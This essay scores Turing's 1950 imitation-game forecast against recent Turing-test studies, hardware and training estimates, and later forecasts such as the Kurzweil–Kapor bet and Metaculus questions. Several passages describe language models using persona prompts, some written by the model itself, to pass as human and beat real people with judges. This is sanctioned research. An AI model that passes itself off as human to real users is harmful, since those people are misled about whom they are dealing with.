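GPT-4.5 won twice as often with the persona as without it. Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025) found an even larger effect in *Judging the Judges*, in which 50 people read transcripts of two-party games and judged whether the witnesses were human. The readers took GPT-4o for a human 84 per cent of the time when it was prompted to write informal, misspelt messages, 64 per cent when it was prompted to be sarcastic, and 30 per cent when it was told little more than to pass as human. They took ELIZA for a human 12 per cent of the time.

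Turing expected people to program the machine, and a page of instructions in English is a very light form of programming, so the objection that the credit belongs to whoever wrote the prompt does not count against his forecast. Jones and Bergen add that ELIZA also depends on human-written instructions, and that further training could build the persona into a model so that it needs no prompt.

Another version of the objection is that the persona is a trick, since a shy teenager who writes in fragments has an excuse for thin answers, much as Goostman did. Jones and Bergen reply that tricks cannot fully explain the results, because the machine had to seem more human than the real person in at least half of its games. On this view, evasive answers might save a machine from being caught but would not lead judges to choose it over a person.

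That reply is too strong. If interrogators believe that only people use slang, a machine that uses slang will beat a person who writes correctly. Jones and Bergen suspect that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if somebody had told them to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

Interrogators made this mistake in a Finnish experiment. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) reports a three-party test of ChatGPT 5.2, run in Finnish in May 2026. The researchers expected the model to fail, partly because everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language and is scarce in training data. In 23 exchanges, interrogators cited colloquial Finnish as their reason for thinking a witness was human. They were right in two, wrong in 15 and undecided in six.

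The Finnish study also bears on how much credit the model deserves for the persona. Bergen had said that earlier models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out how to do so. Segersven and Henttonen told ChatGPT about the experiment and asked it to write the prompt. It described a Finn aged 18 to 35 who chats casually, hesitates, forgets details and is sometimes evasive. This persona is close to Jones and Bergen's, and the model may have drawn on published accounts of earlier tests. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human witness's answer, which removed length as a possible clue.

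Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. Interrogators were therefore right 47 per cent of the time, with an interval of about 32 to 63 per cent, all of it below Turing's 70 per cent. They had no time limit, and games took between 30 and 100 minutes. The sample is small, but the result is evidence that machines can do this in chats longer than five minutes and without a persona written by a researcher.

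*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes a looser trial, in which 17 people and 19 language models held group discussions and everyone judged everyone else. People sometimes mistook the models for humans, but this format is too different from Turing's game to score the results against either bar.

### When machines reached the level in the forecast

The first sound evidence that machines had met Turing's forecast dates from May 2024 if a two-party test, with one interrogator and one witness, counts, and otherwise from March 2025. The 2024 study used random assignment, advance registration and ELIZA as a check. Its interrogators were right about GPT-4 46 per cent of the time and about real people 67 per cent of the time. With equal numbers of each, they would have been right about 57 per cent of the time, below the 70 per cent in Turing's forecast. March 2025 is the better date,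 about 25 years after the one Turing gave, because his forecast was about the imitation game, which has two witnesses, although he also mentioned a version with one.

Machines that could meet Turing's conditions existed somewhat earlier. He forecast what would be possible, and anyone with the right prompt could have met his conditions with LLaMa-3.1-405B, which Meta released in July 2024. GPT-4, released in March 2023, might have met them too, although the two early three-party trials suggest otherwise.

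## Turing's assumptions and later forecasts of the same event

Turing predicted that machines would do well in the imitation game in about fifty years, but it took about seventy-five. He based the date on estimates of the storage, speed and programming the game would require, and the models that now play it well make it possible to check each estimate.

### Storage and speed

Ordinary computers had reached Turing's forecast of 10^9 bits of storage by about 2000, but he underestimated how much a machine would need to play the game well, at least with any method found so far. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At 16 bits each, they take up 6.5 × 10^12 bits, about 6,500 times Turing's figure. Compressed to 4 bits each, they would still take up about 1,600 times his figure.

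LLaMa's size, 6.5 × 10^12 bits, is near the middle, on a logarithmic scale, of the estimates of the brain's capacity that Turing quoted, which ran from 10^10 to 10^15 bits. This may be a coincidence, since a parameter is not a unit of human memory. But Turing assumed that thinking used only a very small part of the brain's capacity, and this moved his own estimate further from the size of the machines that eventually succeeded.

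None of this proves that 10^9 bits are too few. A language model of that size would have about 62 million parameters at 16 bits each, and Jones and Bergen's main studies included no language model nearly that small. Hand-written chatbots like ELIZA fit easily within 10^9 bits, but they don't play the game well enough. A program that does both may be possible, but nobody had written one by 2000 or seems to have been close.

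Hardware growth made up for much of Turing's underestimate. His forecast required storage to grow a hundredfold in fifty years, from the 10^7 bits he thought practicable in 1950. At that pace, machines would not have reached LLaMa's 6.5 × 10^12 bits until about 2095.

His view that machines probably didn't need to be any faster looks much worse. A model like LLaMa performs roughly two operations per parameter, or about 8 × 10^11 in total, to produce one token (a word or part of a word). At a thousand operations a second, roughly the Manchester computer's speed, that would take about 26 years. Meta trained LLaMa on about 15 trillion tokens of text. At about six operations per parameter per token, training required nearly 4 × 10^25 operations, which would take around 10^15 years at the same speed.

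Turing probably erred by comparing single parts. A computer component was about a thousand times as fast as a nerve cell, but the brain has tens of billions of nerve cells working at once, while the computers of 1950 did more or less one thing at a time. A thousandfold advantage per part is far too small to make up for that difference.

### Learning from text

Turing was much more accurate about method. He expected a machine that learns to succeed where programming by hand would be too slow, and it did. A book excerpt in Fortune (2026) quotes a 2018 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said that it works much better to start with a system that has "no linguistic knowledge whatsoever". The system ends up with plenty of linguistic knowledge that people didn't put there. This is close to Turing's notebook full of blank sheets. He also wanted the rules of the game to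 admit machines whose makers could not satisfactorily describe how they worked because the method of building them had been "largely experimental", which is a fair description of language models.

Turing, however, had expected the machine to need about as much teaching as a child. A child who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard about 150 million by the age of twenty, and LLaMa's training text was around 100,000 times as long. Citing Helen Keller, Turing also thought a machine could learn without eyes or legs as long as it and its teacher could communicate in both directions. During most of its training, a language model has no teacher. It predicts the next token in a passage of text, and the training algorithm adjusts its parameters according to how much probability the model gave to the correct token.

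This avoids the problem Turing had noticed with rewards and punishments, that each carries very little information. Text prediction provides a correction at every token, and the correction identifies the right answer instead of just marking the guess as wrong. Developers also use rewards, mostly later in training, which fits Turing's view that they could "at best be a part of the teaching process". He does not seem to have considered that a machine could learn so much from text that people had written for one another. At the end of the paper he suggested starting either with an abstract activity such as chess or by giving the machine good sense organs and teaching it English by pointing at things and naming them. He recommended trying both, but the models that met his forecast learned English in neither way.

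Turing expected a machine that had learned its skills to make mistakes without being told to. His sentence about this is garbled in the original printing: "human fallibility" is likely to be "omitted" in a natural way, "without special 'coaching'". In the annotated edition, Copeland marks "omitted" as presumably a misprint. He must be right, because Turing goes on to explain why learned skills are fallible.

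Language models make mistakes without being told to, but usually not the kind that would make them seem human. GPT-4.5 won about twice as often with a persona prompt as without one. So Turing's earlier answer, that the machine should introduce errors on purpose, was more accurate. He may have been illustrating it in his specimen questions, where a witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gets 105,621, which is 100 too low. Models may need a persona prompt partly to counteract the training companies give them to be knowledgeable and polite assistants.

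The persona results also count against Turing's smaller assumption that the machine's best strategy would be to imitate a man. He considered whether another strategy might work better, but thought it unlikely that there was "any great effect of this kind". A machine that imitated the human witnesses perfectly would win half its games, and GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent. It was still imitating a person, but one who fitted the interrogators' idea of a human better than the actual humans did.

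### Talk of machines thinking

Turing also forecast that by the end of the century people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". A poll would be the right way to score this forecast, because it is about how people use words and what educated people believe, even though Turing had said at the start of the same paper that it was absurd to settle the meaning of "think" with a Gallup poll. Ideally, pollsters would have asked the same question in 1950, in 2000 and today. Without such a series, any score is a matter of judgment.

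After Turing's 1952 broadcast, the BBC polled listeners, and IEEE Spectrum quotes some who objected that thinking was "the God-given prerogative of man" or that a computer would never be more than a "cleverly constructed mass of metal". By the end of the century, people were using the vocabulary more loosely. Ray Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test* (2002), which sets out the rules for a bet against a sceptic, defines a computer as "any form of nonbiological intelligence". AI companies now sell models with a "thinking" mode, and few people find the label odd.

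Educated opinion has changed less than vocabulary. People can usually say that a chatbot is thinking about an answer without being challenged, but they should still expect an argument if they say that it *really* thinks. Jones and Bergen largely accept that the game measures how humanlike a machine seems, not whether it is intelligent. The forecast was therefore right about the use of words, perhaps even on time, but has so far been wrong about opinion.

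### Forecasts made after 1950

In 1952 Turing said it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. Jones and Bergen's interrogators could ask whatever they liked, and they picked the machine as the human more often than they picked the real person. If that counts, Turing's 1950 forecast was about 25 years too early and his 1952 forecast at least 27 years too late. He might have objected that five minutes of small talk was not the test he meant. That objection applies less to the Finnish test of 2026, in which interrogators had no time limit and were still right only 47 per cent of the time.

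James Moor made a vaguer forecast after the January 2000 contest. He told The Dartmouth that it would be "a long, long time" before any program fooled someone after five minutes' conversation, because machines often missed the point of a question and gave coherent answers only in restricted settings. He was right about the programs of the day. Read literally, the forecast failed by 2008 at the latest, when Elbot fooled three interrogators in five-minute tests. If Moor meant fooling people regularly, it took about 25 years, and his wording is too vague to settle whether that was long enough.

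Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, made a forecast that is much easier to check. He bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, and *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) puts the stake at $20,000. A committee with one member from each side and one neutral member chooses three interrogators and three human witnesses. Each interrogator spends two hours with the computer and two hours with each human witness, so a trial takes 24 hours of interviews. The computer and the humans may all invent their life stories.

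To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three interrogators that it is human. The interrogators also rank the four witnesses from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must also equal or beat that of at least two of the three human witnesses.

The first condition is easier to meet than it sounds. An interrogator who picks one of the four at random will miss the computer three times out of four, and with three such interrogators the computer would pass about 84 per cent of the time. The ranking condition is harder, and roughly requires the computer to do as well as the people. A computer that nobody could tell from the people would meet it only somewhat more than half the time in a single trial. Kurzweil required at least three trials but did not specify how many the computer has to win, which could matter a good deal if the result is close.

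Kurzweil derived his date from hardware, much as Turing did, but he focused on speed. He told Science Friday that he had assumed a computer would need about a trillion calculations per second to match a person, and had read the year off a chart of computing power per dollar. That assumption has held up well for conversation, since LLaMA needs about 0.8 trillion operations per token, and one token a second is about the speed of an ordinary typist. But it leaves out training. Kurzweil also expected progress to come from reverse-engineering the human brain, which is not how anyone built these language models.

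Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, has several questions on similar tests. The strictest is *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). The conversations must last at least two hours, and both the interrogators and the human witnesses must be experts on AI and its typical failures. But the pass mark is lenient, because only half of the interrogators need to rate the machine as more human than 20 per cent of the human witnesses. With five witnesses, the machine has to be rated above only one of them, and a machine that nobody could tell from a person would manage this with five interrogators out of six on average. In October 2025 the median forecast was May 2029.

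| Forecast | Conversation | Interrogators | Level required | Date forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Five minutes | Average | Wrong at least 30 per cent of the time | About 2000 | Met in 2025 |
| Turing, 1952 | No limit given | Not experts on machines | "Any chance", no questions barred | 2052 or later | Too late, if the 2025 tests count |
| Moor, 2000 | Five minutes | Not specified | "Fooling someone" | "A long, long time" | Too vague to score |
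| Kurzweil, 2002 | Two hours per witness | Three, chosen by a committee | Two of three fooled, and roughly parity in the ranking | By the end of 2029 | Open |
| Metaculus users, October 2025 | At least two hours | Experts on AI | Half rate it above 20 per cent of the people | May 2029 (median) | Open |

The Metaculus forecasts show how much the conditions matter. Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* (2020) stood at 85 per cent in October 2025. On the same date, users gave the expert test only slightly better than even odds of being passed before 2030. Both tests involve two-hour conversations, and the expert test has the lower bar, so most of the gap presumably comes from the interrogators' expertise. Some of the gap may reflect who answered, since 525 people forecast the bet and 175 the expert test.

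The interrogators will probably decide the bet too. People have still been fooled in longer conversations, both in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games and in the Finnish ones, some of which lasted well over an hour. But those interrogators were not experts with two hours for each witness, and Kapor's side will have a say in choosing the interrogators for the bet. Kurzweil is more likely to win, though 85 per cent looks a little high because the outcome depends so heavily on a committee.

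A forecast tied to a particular contest also risks becoming impossible to resolve if the contest ends. Metaculus asked when a program would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, but had to resolve the question as ambiguous because the contest no longer exists. A Turing test of the same "silver" standard is also one of the conditions in Metaculus's much larger question about the first "weakly general" AI, a single system that can do several different tasks. The Decoder reports that the forecast for that question was 2050 in early 2020, later October 2042, and about a year after that January 2026. The January 2026 forecast proved too early, and in October 2026 Metaculus showed a median of September 2027.

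### Too early and too late

Turing's 1950 forecast was too optimistic, but most recent forecasts of AI have been too pessimistic. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored predictions against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

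Some forecasts of AI progress were far too slow. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd, who was more bullish than most, expected models to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94 per cent by September.

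Todd's timing slightly favours his conclusion. He was writing in October, so forecasts for the end of 2026 that AI had already beaten counted as too low, while those it had not yet reached could still come true. Likewise, a forecast for 2054 can so far only have proved too late. This can't explain a gap between 32 and 94 per cent, but it is a reason not to take the proportion of underestimates too literally.

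Like Turing's forecast, *AI 2027*, a prominent recent scenario in which AI advances extremely fast, predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two members of the group behind the detailed scenario, put progress on quantitative measures at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75 per cent. Turing expected machines to do well in the imitation game after 50 years, and it took 75, which is 67 per cent of his predicted pace on the same scale.

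The similarity is mostly a coincidence, because the forecasters had such different evidence. Todd and the *AI 2027* team could extend measured trends by a year or two. Todd attributes much of his error to being unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one. Turing had no trend in conversational ability to extend, because no machine in 1950 could hold a conversation. He could project only storage with any confidence, and storage turned out not to be enough.
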